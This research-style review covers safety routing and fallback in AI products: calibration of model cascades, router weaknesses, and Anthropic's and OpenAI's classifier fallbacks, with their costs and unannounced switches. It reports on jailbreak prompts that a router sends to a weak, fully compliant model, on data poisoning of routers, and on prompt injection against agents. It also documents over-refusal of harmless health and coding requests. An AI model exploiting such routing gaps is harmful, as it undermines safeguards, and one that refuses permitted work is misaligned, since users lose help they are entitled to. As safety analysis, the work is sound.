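The bound allows for the chance that the calibration set is unrepresentative. Suppose the permitted failure rate is 30% and the confidence level is 90%. If 100 of 400 questions above a threshold are unsafe, the observed rate is 25% and the bound is about 28%, so the threshold qualifies. If 10 of 40 are unsafe, the observed rate is still 25%, but the bound is about 36%, so the threshold doesn't qualify.

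The guarantee is that, with at least 90% probability over the random choice of calibration questions, the failure rate among questions sent to Mixtral stays within the limit. It doesn't cap the total number of wrong answers, because questions that both models get wrong count as safe. It also applies only to the average, so the failure rate in one subject can exceed the limit if lower rates in others offset it. The search for a threshold assumes that the failure rate falls as the threshold rises, which held for more than 99% of the steps tested.

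On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Uddin and Bauer set a failure limit of 30%. The gate kept 36.7% of test questions on Mixtral, and 28.0% of those were failures. A threshold tuned in the usual way, with no allowance for chance, kept 59.6% but exceeded the limit, with a failure rate of 31.7%. On MMLU, with a limit of 20%, the gate kept 90.3% of questions on Mixtral with a failure rate of 19.1%, and cut costs by 87%.

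These limits are loose. Sending every question to Mixtral would have given failure rates of about 35% on GSM8K and 22% on MMLU, so the gate lowered them by only about seven and three percentage points, respectively. The gate also judged individual questions poorly, with an AUROC of 0.58 on GSM8K and 0.68 on MMLU. A weak gate can still meet the guarantee, but only by sending more questions to GPT-4.

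The guarantee also requires later questions to come from the same mix as the calibration questions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90% of the questions sent to Mixtral are easy and 10% are hard, and that it fails on 10% of the easy ones and 60% of the hard ones. Its overall failure rate is 15%, within a limit of 20%. If hard questions later make up half of those sent to Mixtral, the rate rises to 35%, even though the gate and the models have not changed. Uddin and Bauer acknowledge that a change in the mix can break the guarantee, but they did not test how far the failure rate would exceed the limit.

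### What happens when the requests change

*Accuracy and Robustness of Model Cascades Under Data Perturbations* (2026) describes the effect of such changes on confidence-based cascades as largely unexplored. Bhatti and Vaddina (2026), in *False Floors*, measured the effect on routers designed to reduce harm. Their main data came from HELM Safety, a benchmark that records how 44 models responded to 393 risky requests in seven categories. The router predicted from the text of a request how likely each model was to respond harmfully, and used the predictions to choose a model.

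When the test requests came from categories in the router's training data, its predictions had an AUROC of 0.856, and it caused less harm on average than the best single model chosen with hindsight. When Bhatti and Vaddina held back whole categories for the test, the AUROC fell to 0.651. With two models to choose from, the tuned version of the router then used both in only 0.5% of trials, and with larger pools it used only one model in every trial. A safety classifier has the same problem whenever someone finds a kind of misuse that its developers did not anticipate.

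Bhatti and Vaddina also showed that a common way of scoring routers can be unfair to them. Researchers often compare a router with the single model that did best on the test data, but a provider has to choose its model before seeing that data. When whole categories were held back, choosing the single model in hindsight lowered its harm rate by 4.5 to 11.3 percentage points. This doesn't undermine Li and colleagues' comparison, because choosing in hindsight gave no advantage there with the full pool of models.

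### What routers respond to

In *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?*, Kassem, Schölkopf and Jin (2026) found direct evidence that routers route requests mostly by subject rather than difficulty. They collected easy questions that a weak model answers as well as a strong one, so a router that judged difficulty would send them to the weak model. They tested three of the RouteLLM routers and two commercial ones from Amazon. The table shows the share of each kind of request that went to the strong model.

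| Router | Simple arithmetic | Easy programming problems | Writing tasks | Harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RouteLLM, matrix factorization | 100% | 99.8% | 20% | 4% |
| RouteLLM, BERT classifier | 98% | 100% | 45% | 8% |
| RouteLLM, language-model classifier | 100% | 100% | 55% | 48% |
| Amazon, choosing between Meta models | 70% | 24% | 75% | 69.3% |
| Amazon, choosing between Anthropic models | 64% | 7% | 70% | 10% |
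| Random choice | 50% | 51% | 55% | 50% |

The RouteLLM routers sent almost all the arithmetic and programming to the strong model, however easy it was. The Amazon routers sent it few of the easy programming problems but still most of the arithmetic. Single words could change a router's decision. When Kassem and colleagues added mathematical or programming keywords to writing, science and role-play requests that had gone to the weak model, 98% switched to the strong one. Adjusting the threshold didn't help the router tell easy problems from hard ones. Between thresholds of 0.6 and 0.8, the share of mathematics questions going to the strong model fell from 100% to zero, but role-play requests moved to the weak model too.

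Kassem and colleagues tested 50 harmful prompts from AdvBench, a standard set of requests for dangerous or illegal help, in plain form and with two kinds of jailbreak. The weak model was Mistral-7B and the strong one was GPT-4o. The matrix-factorization router sent between 84% and 98% of the prompts to Mistral, depending on the form. These routers had learned which answers people preferred, not which requests were dangerous. Of 48 harmful prompts that went to the weak model, 45 closely resembled examples in the training data. Kassem and colleagues warn that an attacker could exploit this by planting examples in that data. A more innocent explanation is that people preferred answers from weak models over refusals from strong ones, but the experiment can't show whether they did.

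### From saving money to limiting harm

Researchers use average accuracy to judge cost-saving systems that pass hard requests up to a stronger model. The success of safety fallback, which passes flagged requests down to a weaker model, depends on a few requests that could do severe damage. A good average is weak evidence that a system handles those few requests well. Li and colleagues' routers, for example, performed well overall but missed most of the questions that only a few models could answer.

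Jitkrittum and colleagues' argument also applies when requests are sent to a weaker model instead of a stronger one. The benefit of switching still depends on what both models would do, but a safety classifier usually scores only the request. That is enough if the fallback model is harmless on everything the classifier flags, but not if it is good at one of the dangerous tasks, as Opus 4.8 was at finding the software vulnerabilities in the Amazon case.

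Uddin and Bauer's calibration could in principle limit the share of harmful requests that stay on the strong model, but such requests are so rare that it would need a very large sample. In the earlier invented example, one in 200,000 of the requests that stayed was harmful. To guarantee a rate no higher than that with 90% confidence, a provider would need about 460,000 correctly labeled calibration requests below the classifier's threshold if none were harmful, and more if any were. Uddin and Bauer had about 2,100 calibration questions for the larger of their two datasets. Attackers would also change their wording in response to the classifier, so the calibration requests would no longer be representative of later ones.

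The keyword experiment suggests that safety classifiers could also rely too much on vocabulary, but its 98% figure doesn't apply to them. Developers train these classifiers to detect danger rather than predict preferences, so they may depend less on particular words. A classifier that did depend on them would flag the student for mentioning a viral shell and miss an attacker who avoided the term.

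Most router tests also leave out multi-turn conversations. *MultiTurnRoute* (2026) notes that existing routers handle each request separately. This includes SafeRoute, which saves money by using a large safety classifier only on inputs that are hard for a small one. Such a router may miss a harmful task split across several messages. Anthropic's classifiers check the whole conversation, so tests on single requests can't show how well they catch these split tasks.

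### Is a weaker model also a safer one?

The danger from a model depends on how often it complies with harmful requests and how much its answers help. A weaker model usually helps less, but it may comply more. In an invented example, a strong model complies with 1% of harmful requests and each answer does damage of 10,000, for an average of 100 per request. A weak model complies with 50%. If each of its answers does damage of 100, the average is 50 and the weak model is safer. If each does damage of 5,000, the average is 2,500 and the weak model is 25 times as dangerous.

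In tests by Kassem and colleagues, Mistral-7B complied with every harmful prompt, whether it was plain, used a simple jailbreak, or used a more persuasive one. GPT-4o complied with none of the plain prompts, none of those using the simpler jailbreak, and 60% of those using the more persuasive one. The router sent most of the plain prompts to Mistral, so more than 90% of them succeeded, compared with none when GPT-4o handled them. Kassem and colleagues used another language model to judge success and did not measure how useful the answers would be to a criminal.

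*Dialectics of Alignment* (Hashemzadeh, Huang and colleagues, 2026) also found high compliance in small models. On requests covering 19 kinds of harm, a language-model judge rated only 17.4% of Mistral-7B's responses as safe, and 11.6% of those from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. GPT-4 refused outright about 75% of requests in four of the categories, even though the researchers had asked it for safe, informative answers instead of refusals. Safety ratings and refusal rates measure different things, so these figures can't be compared exactly.

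The same experiment suggests that low capability isn't the main reason for high compliance. Hashemzadeh and colleagues added small trained components to Mistral-7B, along with a router that combined them inside the model. This raised the share of safe responses to 90.8% without changing the underlying model. A weak model with good safety training can therefore refuse reliably, and Mistral-7B's results are a poor guide to a recent fallback model such as Opus 5.

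In biology, whether fallback reduces risk depends more on the weaker model's ability than on its compliance. A small model may be able to explain mail fraud about as well as a large one, so compliance matters most for that request. Designing a virus takes long and difficult research, and a model that can't do the research adds little danger even if it tries to help. The evidence from Mistral concerns compliance, not ability, so it doesn't contradict Anthropic's claim that Opus 5 gives an attacker less help than Fable 5. Testing that claim would require comparing how far each model gets on the dangerous task itself.

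A provider can also reduce harm by protecting the fallback model. Bhatti and Vaddina examined tests in which attackers hide instructions in material that an AI agent reads. With GPT-4o, the strongest defence lowered the attackers' success rate from 47.7% to 6.8%, and defences reduced harm more than changing the model across their data. They used logged runs to simulate a system that hands over to another model when an agent does not flag an attack. For the same attack, the estimated harm rose or fell depending on which fallback model took over.

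Across the 44 models in HELM Safety, a model chosen at random responded harmfully about 34% of the time, and the safest model did so 3.3% of the time. But the safest model also refused harmless requests at 1.62 times the median rate, so a provider that chose it as a fallback would refuse more requests from the harmless users whom fallback is meant to help.

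## What deployed fallback systems report about errors and lost capability

Anthropic's Fable models have the best-documented fallback system in public use. Between June and November 2026, the company published how the fallback works, how often it triggers and how the models score with it on, and outside testers added their own measurements. OpenAI has published its rules for flagged requests but few numbers.

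### Fable's fallback in everyday use

Anthropic runs classifiers on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 for four areas: offensive cybersecurity (such as writing malware), dual-use biology, distillation (extracting a model's abilities to train a competing one), and a narrow set of tasks in building frontier language models. According to the changelog of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the last area had a hidden safeguard for the first two days, until Anthropic replaced it with an ordinary fallback.

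At launch, Opus 4.8 answered everything the classifiers flagged. Flagged biology questions now go to the newer Opus 5, so a researcher who triggers the classifier gets a better substitute than she would have in June. Flagged cybersecurity requests still go to Opus 4.8. Opus 5 would be an odd choice for those because it has its own cybersecurity classifiers, and Anthropic sends the requests they flag to Opus 4.8 too.

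Automatic switching is on by default in Anthropic's apps, where users see a notice and a label on the reply. By contrast, *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the AI newsletter The Batch, reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, recorded each switch as a separate event in its log rather than in the text of the answer. Professional testers had to search the logs to learn which model had done the work. A company that runs the tool overnight and reads the results in the morning would have to do the same.

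Developers who use the models through the API, the interface for other companies' software, get a refusal by default. Anthropic returns it with the HTTP status code 200, which normally signals success, and with no content if the classifier blocked the request before the model wrote anything. Software that checks only for error codes can therefore treat a blocked request as answered. A developer who wants fallback can name up to three models for the system to try in order. If the substitute has reached its own usage limit, which can happen when traffic is heavy, the user gets the refusal.

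Billing has become less favourable to biologists. In June, developers paid nothing for a refusal that came before any output. By September, Anthropic was charging for such refusals in biology, distillation and frontier AI development, though not in cybersecurity. If a fallback model then answers, the developer also pays for that answer at the second model's rates, minus a credit for reprocessing the conversation. At Fable 5's input price of $10 per million tokens (the word fragments that models read), a flagged request with a 100,000-token document attached would cost about $1, not including the charge for the weaker model's answer.

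Anthropic says charging for refusals disrupts coordinated attacks on its safeguards. This makes sense, because an attacker could otherwise probe a classifier for free. Anthropic also says it charges in the areas where false positives are rarest. But under its definition, refusing a dual-use biology question isn't a false positive, so the student with the viral shell would still pay for the refusal.

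### The safety margin and the people inside it

Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into benign, ambiguous and harmful. It aims to block ambiguous and harmful requests, plus a safety margin of requests that are probably benign. It made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. Anthropic judges jailbreaks by how far into the blocked range they reach. A minor jailbreak reaches only the margin or slightly beyond, a narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks a specific dangerous behaviour, and a universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of dangerous behaviours.

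Tests before the launch suggest that Fable 5's classifiers missed little. An outside partner sent the model single harmful requests about cyberattacks, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and the model complied with none. A bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find flaws, produced no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours, although the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short initial test. Fable 5 with fallback scored about the same as Opus 4.8 on tests of cyberattack skills, which is consistent with the classifiers catching nearly everything. None of these tests measured how much the classifiers hindered harmless users.

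The loss of capability can be large even when a classifier is accurate. In a hypothetical example, a provider receives a million requests, of which 0.1% are harmful. The classifier catches 99% of the harmful requests and flags 2% of the harmless ones.

| | Harmful requests | Harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 990 | 19,980 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 979,020 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 |

Although the classifier is right about 98% of harmless requests and 99% of harmful ones, more than 95% of the notices for the 20,970 flagged requests go to people who asked for nothing dangerous.

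In the same example, the classifier without the margin might catch 95% of harmful requests and flag 0.3% of harmless ones, which gives 950 correct flags and 2,997 false ones. Adding the margin catches 40 more harmful requests but flags 16,983 more harmless ones, or about 425 for each extra harmful request caught. In the earlier example, one harmful answer outweighed the strong model's extra usefulness to 3,300 harmless users, so this margin would be well worth having. If the harm were ten times smaller, it would outweigh the extra usefulness to only 330 users, and the margin would not be worth having.

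A second check can remove many of the false flags. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* describes how this works for cybersecurity on Opus 5. A small detector called a probe checks the model's internal activity on every request and passes anything suspicious to a second model, which evaluates the input and output. If the second model kept 98% of the 990 harmful requests above flagged and cleared 90% of the harmless ones, about 970 harmful and 1,998 harmless requests would remain flagged. About a third of the flagged requests would then be harmful, up from about a twentieth, but the system would miss about 20 more harmful requests.

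The fallback model may be the remaining weak point. The blog post *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) reports from the system card for Fable 5.1 that every successful attack in Anthropic's own tests ran on the fallback model. This is less alarming if the fallback model is of little use to attackers, but it supports the case for protecting that model as well as the strong one.

### Six months of tuning

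Anthropic has adjusted the classifiers with almost every release.

| 2026 | Change | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|
| June | Fable 5 launches with broad classifiers | Fallback in fewer than 5% of sessions |
| July | Stricter cybersecurity classifier | Blocks the technique found at Amazon more than 99% of the time; flags more harmless coding and debugging |
| August | Retrained biology classifier | About 85% fewer biology fallbacks |
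| September | Fable 5.1 may search for software vulnerabilities | About 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session in Claude Code |
| November | Fable 5.2 | About 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1 |

The launch figure counts sessions, not requests. If each request had a 0.25% chance of triggering a classifier, independently of the others, about 5% of sessions with 20 requests would contain a fallback. The same classifier would affect a much smaller share of short sessions and a much larger share of long ones. The figure is also not an error rate, because it includes fallbacks that Anthropic intended. Anthropic says that in sessions without a fallback, Fable 5 performs effectively as well as Mythos 5, the same model with some safeguards lifted for vetted organisations.

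On June 12 the US government placed export controls on Fable 5, and Anthropic suspended it for everyone because it could not check users' nationality. The model returned on July 1 with a classifier aimed at the technique the Amazon researchers had reported. Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier would flag harmless coding work more often but gave no figure for the increase. According to paddo, users came to believe that the model itself had got worse, until an outside benchmark run showed that it was unchanged and that the classifier was sending the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8.

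For the August update, Anthropic rewrote the rules for which biology content its classifier should catch, with advice from experts inside and outside the company. The new rules described harmless uses in detail. Anthropic then generated new training data from them, retrained the classifier and checked that it still flagged harmful and dual-use requests. People asking about lab results or symptoms benefited most. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still triggered fallback.

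Anthropic says its September changes cut false positives in cybersecurity by 60%, partly because Fable 5.1 is now allowed to look for vulnerabilities. In June, however, the company listed vulnerability-hunting among the ambiguous requests it meant to block, so by its own definition flagging them was not an error. The 60% therefore combines better classification with a more permissive policy, and the announcement doesn't separate the two. Fable 5.1 still hands requests to a weaker model when they involve penetration testing (authorised attacks that look for weaknesses), writing exploits, or searching for vulnerabilities in compiled programs.

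The latest figures come from early testing of Fable 5.2 in three of Anthropic's products. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reports that cybersecurity blocks fell by about 60% and biology blocks by about 40%. If other areas contributed few blocks, an overall fall of 55% implies that about three-quarters of Fable 5.1's blocks were in cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) confirms that the two models still differ only in their safeguards.

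If the reductions multiply, biology fallbacks are now at about 9% of their launch level, and cybersecurity fallbacks at about 16% of their level before Fable 5.1. Both estimates are rough, because Anthropic measured the changes on different products at different times. The rates would also fall if the people most affected stopped using the model, and Anthropic has advised professional biologists not to rely on it. Fewer blocks could also mean a classifier misses more harmful requests. Anthropic says Fable 5.2's safeguards are as robust as its predecessor's, but the fall in blocks isn't enough to confirm this.

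### What fallback cost on Terminal-Bench

Terminal-Bench 2.1 tests whether a model can complete tasks by typing commands into a computer. According to R&D World's (2026) table of the system card's results, Mythos 5 scored 88.0%, Fable 5 84.3% and Opus 4.8 82.7%. Fable 5's score includes trials in which Opus 4.8 took over, which made up 20.9% of its trials according to the reference site Agentpedia.

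A simple mixture of the two models predicts a higher score than Fable 5 achieved. If Mythos-level work produced 79.1% of the results and Opus 4.8 the rest, the score would be

0.791 × 88.0 + 0.209 × 82.7 ≈ 86.9%.

The actual score is 2.6 points lower. Mythos 5 led Opus 4.8 by 5.3 points, and fallback in about a fifth of trials coincided with the loss of 3.7 of those points, or about 70% of the lead.

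Chance could explain the shortfall. Digital Applied (2026) notes that the scores are averages over five trials. If there were about 90 tasks and the trials were independent, the standard error of the difference between the predicted and actual scores would be about 2.1 points. A gap of at least 2.6 points in either direction would then occur by chance more than one time in five. The true standard error is probably smaller, because a model passes some tasks every time and fails others every time.

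The mixture also assumes that the flagged tasks are typical. Let *g* be the average number of points lost on trials that fell back, compared with what Mythos 5 would have scored on them. If fallback explains the whole drop, then

88.0 − 0.209 × *g* = 84.3,

so *g* is about 17.7. It isn't enough for the flagged tasks to be hard, because hard tasks lower Mythos 5's score too. They have to be tasks on which the substitute does much worse than Mythos 5. If task selection were the whole explanation, Opus 4.8 would trail by 17.7 points on the flagged fifth and by only about 2 points on the rest. That is plausible for a classifier meant to detect the skills in which the strong model is unusually good.

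The handover itself may also hurt performance. Digital Applied reports that the switches happened partway through the tasks, so Opus 4.8 had to continue work it had not planned. When a classifier interrupts a streaming reply, Anthropic's API passes on the text written so far but not the reasoning or tool calls in that reply. If the benchmark runs worked similarly, Opus 4.8 had to reconstruct the plan from what was left. To separate this effect from task selection, Anthropic could run Opus 4.8 on the flagged tasks from the start. A score close to that of the interrupted trials would suggest that task selection was responsible, while a much higher score would suggest that the handover was.

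A later result makes it less likely that the earlier gap was pure chance. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% and Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%, a gap in the same direction even though Fable 5.1's classifiers are more precise. paddo attributes this gap to cybersecurity safeguards triggering on tasks unrelated to cybersecurity.

Other kinds of work show almost no loss. Fable 5 scored 80.0% and Mythos 5 scored 80.3% on SWE-bench Pro, a test of fixing problems in real software projects. Both scored 85.0% on OSWorld-Verified, a test of operating a desktop computer. The classifiers may therefore remove most of the benefit of the stronger model for a programmer who administers servers from the command line, while someone who mostly fixes bugs may never notice them.

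### What independent testers found

Several outside groups tested Fable 5 before Anthropic suspended it in June, and their results depended heavily on how they treated flagged questions. Vals AI, an evaluation company, scored the model two ways on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. When Opus 4.8 answered the questions that Fable 5 refused, the score was 93.18%, Vals's second-best on record. When each refusal counted as a failure, the score was 55.56%, which ranked 94th.

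The 37.6-point difference between the scores is the share of questions that Fable 5 refused and Opus 4.8 got right. Fable 5 itself answered at least 55.6% of the questions. If both scores describe the same run, Fable 5 refused between 38% and 44% of the questions, and Opus 4.8 was right on at least 85% of those. This is good evidence for Anthropic's claim that fallback is much better than refusal. The same change in scoring moved Vals's overall index only from 75.14% to 74.92%, so an overall average can hide a large difference like this one.

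Opus 4.8 can already answer most exam questions, so they probably understate what a working scientist loses. In blind comparisons before the launch, Anthropic's scientists preferred Mythos 5's molecular biology hypotheses to those of Opus-class models about 80% of the time. A molecular biologist using Fable 5 would usually have received hypotheses from an Opus-class model.

Agents' Last Exam, which sets long tasks with checkable outcomes, shows a clearer loss. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed alone, against 15.8% for Opus 4.8 and 23.8% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The pass rate was 17.6% on the tasks the safeguards diverted to Opus 4.8. Fable 5's combined score was 22.0%, behind GPT-5.5's 24.0%.

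It is unclear whether Fable 5 would have ranked first without fallback. The evaluators reported that it refused about 35% of the tasks, but its combined score of 22.0% fits a diverted share of only about 15%, so they may have counted refusals and diversions differently. If Fable 5 would have beaten Opus 4.8 by the same seven points on the diverted tasks, fallback lowered its combined score by about one point at a 15% share and 2.5 points at 35%. Fable 5 trailed GPT-5.5 by two points, so only the larger loss would have kept it from first place.

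Scoring rules can also distort comparisons between versions of the same model. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1 scored 31.4% on AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, up from 17.1% for Fable 5. But Anthropic gave Fable 5 a zero on every task where the safeguards intervened, and let an Opus model finish such tasks for Fable 5.1. Some of the 14-point gain may therefore come from the change in scoring.

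### Why a session average hides the people most affected

A model that falls back in an average of 5% of sessions could still be nearly useless to some professions. If life scientists accounted for 1% of sessions and 90% of theirs fell back, compared with 4% of everyone else's, the average would still be 4.9%. Fable 5 refused nearly all of Vals AI's biology and cybersecurity questions, which suggests that 90% is plausible.

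Fallbacks at launch also affected people with no professional interest in biology. For *Safety-Filter Fallback on Consumer-Health Questions in a Large Language Model*, Adiniaev, Omar and colleagues (2026) entered 500 common health questions into Fable 5 between June 9 and June 12. The model passed 243 of them (48.6%) to Opus 4.8. The rate was 88.9% for questions about cancer, 79.3% for reproductive health and 68.0% for infectious disease. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered about 90% of the questions that had triggered a fallback.

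The classifier seemed to respond to vocabulary more than to danger. Questions containing "survive" triggered the fallback 95% of the time, those containing "cancer" 90% and those containing "cured" 87%. Kassem and colleagues' keyword experiment had shown a similar weakness in cost-saving routers, and here it affected frightened patients. The sample was the first 500 questions in alphabetical order, which may have overrepresented some opening words. The rate for all health questions could therefore be quite different, but the sampling method is unlikely to explain such large differences between subjects.

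Anthropic's August update was aimed at questions like these, and it shows how an average can improve without helping those who are worst off. If 850 of every 1,000 biology fallbacks came from everyday health questions and 150 from researchers' questions, the company could achieve its 85% reduction by ending fallbacks for the everyday questions alone. The real proportions are unknown, but Anthropic's description of what changed roughly fits this pattern.

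Some users may trigger the classifier whatever they type. The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits* relays a complaint from Mike Famulare, a scientist at the Institute for Disease Modeling, that Claude Code switched to Opus 4.8 on the first turn of essentially every session, even when he had typed only "hello!" and the session contained no files. This is one person's report, but Anthropic's classifiers read stored memory as well as the latest message, so a record of someone's earlier work might be enough to trigger them.

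A disease modeller whose requests always go to the weaker model needs to know this so she can choose another product or apply for trusted access.

### How OpenAI handles flagged cybersecurity requests

OpenAI reroutes some requests and blocks others, depending on the product. The system card for GPT-5.3-Codex provided for sending some high-risk traffic in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to a less capable model. The practice drew complaints in February 2026. In the API, a developer whose traffic looks suspicious gets an error with the code "cyber_policy" instead of a response from a weaker model.

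The API rules depend on whether OpenAI stores the customer's data. For most customers, OpenAI looks for suspicious activity across their traffic and temporarily withdraws access to the model when that activity passes a threshold. For organisations with an agreement that OpenAI will retain none of their data, it also blocks individual requests, sometimes while a reply is streaming. OpenAI doesn't explain the difference, but it has less to review later when it keeps no record of past traffic, so stopping a request at once matters more.

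One user's behaviour can cut off a developer's other users, because OpenAI may suspend the whole organisation if the developer hasn't given each user a separate identifier. If it has, OpenAI may suspend only that user, after warnings and a human review. A suspension can last seven days unless the developer appeals successfully.

Mistakes therefore affect the two companies' users differently. With Anthropic's fallback, many people get a weaker model, and in its apps they keep it for the rest of the conversation unless they switch back. OpenAI's API checks let security researchers keep the strong model for longer, but a mistake can leave them without it for a week. A company whose product depends on the model might well prefer frequent fallbacks to a rare suspension.

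Both have the same difficulty judging intent. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a request to find vulnerabilities in "my code", which could come from a developer fixing a program or an attacker planning to break into it. OpenAI warned that its classifiers might affect legitimate security work while it adjusted them, and offered vetted users a way around the restrictions. It expects the API checks to affect only a small portion of traffic, but gives no figure.

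### The figures that providers keep to themselves

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to publish the share of flagged requests that turn out to be harmless. A reader would need that figure to replace the invented 95% above with a real number. The companies also don't publish how many harmful requests their classifiers miss in ordinary use. Tests by hired attackers give some idea of this, but real attackers choose different methods and don't report the ones that work.

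Anthropic and OpenAI also haven't published fallback rates by profession or field, so a virologist can't find out how often she would lose the model she is paying for. Neither company has reported how much worse the substitute's answers are on real users' flagged requests. Benchmarks are a poor measure of this, as the difference between the GPQA and Terminal-Bench results shows. Anthropic invites users to report mistaken blocks, and OpenAI accepts appeals, but neither seems to have said how many it receives or upholds.

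Anthropic could estimate several of these figures. When it launched Fable 5, it began keeping traffic on its most capable models for 30 days, partly to find false positives. Reviewers could label a random sample of flagged requests by field and by whether they were harmful, then compare both models' answers to the harmless ones. The missed requests would be much harder to count. In the example above, there are 10 among 979,030 unflagged requests, so a random sample of 10,000 would most likely contain none.

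## Three cases of unannounced changes, and how outsiders can detect them

Most of the figures above describe switches that a provider announces as they happen. Between September 2025 and June 2026, OpenAI twice moved requests to a model the user had not chosen and showed no notice, and Anthropic once weakened a model's answers while still presenting them under that model's name. In all three cases the company had published a general warning beforehand, but users could not tell from it which of the replies they received had changed.

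### ChatGPT, September 2025

In late September 2025, OpenAI began testing a router in ChatGPT that sent messages on sensitive or emotional topics to GPT-5 or a reasoning model. Each message was routed separately, so a user who had chosen the older GPT-4o might get one reply from GPT-5 and the next from GPT-4o. *OpenAI rolls out safety routing system, parental controls on ChatGPT* (Bellan, 2025) links the change to incidents in which some ChatGPT models had validated users' delusions, and to a lawsuit over a teenage boy's suicide after months of conversations with ChatGPT.

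OpenAI considered the thinking version of GPT-5 its best-equipped model for such conversations, so in its view it was not sending people to a weaker one. Many users disagreed. According to The Decoder, an update that spring had made GPT-4o so flattering that it sometimes affirmed destructive emotions, and OpenAI rolled the update back. People who had grown attached to GPT-4o then found GPT-5 cold.

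Others used GPT-4o to write fiction. Diana (2025), in *Behavior regression in GPT-4o narrative and psychological depth (Oct 2025)*, rated its writing on seven qualities, such as subtext and rhythm, and reported that its score fell from 14 out of 14 to 4 within days. She scored the passages herself, knowing which were new, so her numbers are weak evidence about the model. But her review shows why "better" was in dispute, since OpenAI was judging how the model handled a crisis and she was judging a scene about guilt.

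OpenAI had given partial warning. Its post in early September covered conversations that showed signs of acute distress, but the router that users encountered at the end of the month also reacted to milder emotional topics, as Nick Turley confirmed in a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced. Seven weeks earlier, during the launch of GPT-5, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised to "make it more transparent about which model is answering a given query" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

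The rerouted replies carried no notice, and ChatGPT named the model only if the user asked. Nield reported in *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* that paying users had no way to turn the routing off. One called the menu for choosing a model "UI theater".

Users uncovered the details themselves. According to The Decoder, a technical review by a user called Lex found that ChatGPT often sent harmless personal or emotional messages, as well as questions about its own persona or awareness, to a stricter model internally named "gpt-5-chat-safety". A second model, which Turley's statement did not mention, appeared to handle requests that might be illegal.

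By October, OpenAI had added a note under some replies. A participant in Diana's thread quoted its wording from the company's help page: "Used GPT-5", followed by an explanation that ChatGPT routes some sensitive conversations to models that take extra care with them. The note was an event notice that gave a reason, but it was not prominent. Another participant said the phone app did not show it, and that on a computer it appeared only when the pointer rested on a small icon.

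OpenAI explained on the same help page that a model's statements about its own identity are generated text and can be wrong, and that users should rely on the note instead. Anyone who followed Turley's September advice to ask ChatGPT which model was active could therefore have received a false answer.

A label without a reason can also mislead. *GPT‑5 Used Despite Selecting GPT‑4o*, an undated complaint on OpenAI's forum, reports that "GPT-5 used" appeared under replies while the menu still showed GPT-4o. The user could not tell whether OpenAI had swapped the model or mislabeled it.

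### What ChatGPT shows now

OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, so the switch that caused the original dispute no longer occurs. ChatGPT has continued to label at least some replies that come from a model other than the one selected. *GPT-5.5 thinking silently routed to 5.4 for 8 days* describes a user who had chosen GPT-5.5 and saw "used GPT-5.4 thinking" on every reply. The switch was therefore visible, despite the word "silently" in the title, but the user had no explanation for it and no way to switch back.

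Other switches seem to have gone unlabeled. In August 2026, a subscriber in *5.6 pro model has been automatically downgraded* (2026) found that requests for GPT-5.6 Pro were going to GPT-5.5 mini, a much smaller model. Another subscriber, in *Possible GPT-5.6 Sol routing mismatch* (2026), chose GPT-5.6 with extended thinking and also got GPT-5.5 mini. That subscriber saw no notice of a fallback or a usage limit. A third user said the information attached to the replies still named the chosen model.

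In the first of these threads, OpenAI replied that it may temporarily limit access to some models because of account activity, even for paying subscribers, and that it could not give details of the checks. It said it had improved the behaviour, and it closed the thread. OpenAI did not say whether the activity was dangerous, automated or in breach of some other rule, so this may not have been safety routing. In *Troubleshooting model feature access*, OpenAI tells users that they "may receive" a notification when it limits their access, which does not promise a notification for every switch.

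### Codex, February 2026

GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model for which OpenAI switched on its safeguards for high cybersecurity capability. When classifiers flagged a Codex request as risky, GPT-5.2 answered it instead. *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026) explains that after repeated flags, OpenAI could also reroute every request from an account, including those unrelated to security, until the user passed an identity check or the restriction expired.

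OpenAI disclosed the policy when it released the model on February 5. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) listed "routing some high-risk traffic to a less capable model" among the company's safeguards. It also stated that logged-in users would have the model's advanced abilities by default, and that those who often used these abilities for high-risk security work would have to verify their identity to keep them. A web developer who read this would reasonably have concluded that it did not apply to her.

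*GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026) is one user's account of the switch on February 12. He had worked with Codex since the morning. In the afternoon it became much slower and its replies felt different, so he turned on detailed logging. The log entry for a completed response listed a version of GPT-5.2 dated December 2025. He later added that the problem had returned even though he had verified his identity with OpenAI.

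At that point, Codex had no general notice to tell users when it was rerouting them. In *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user pasted what appears to be a company statement saying that OpenAI planned to add these notices throughout Codex, with a link to its trusted-access programme. In the meantime, users could find the substitute model's name only if they knew where to look in the logs.

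Mistaken rerouting caused some of the February complaints, though nobody outside OpenAI can say how many. Users at the time attributed some of the rerouting to a bug that OpenAI had since fixed. Vaughan also collected reports of false positives from Codex's public issue tracker, one of them from February. By April, users were reporting flags on routine changes to a program's interface and on an entry in a machine-learning competition. An OpenAI collaborator told one of these users that the report would help tune the classifier. Vaughan lists login code, network protocols and security tests among the common triggers, all of which superficially resemble an attacker's work.

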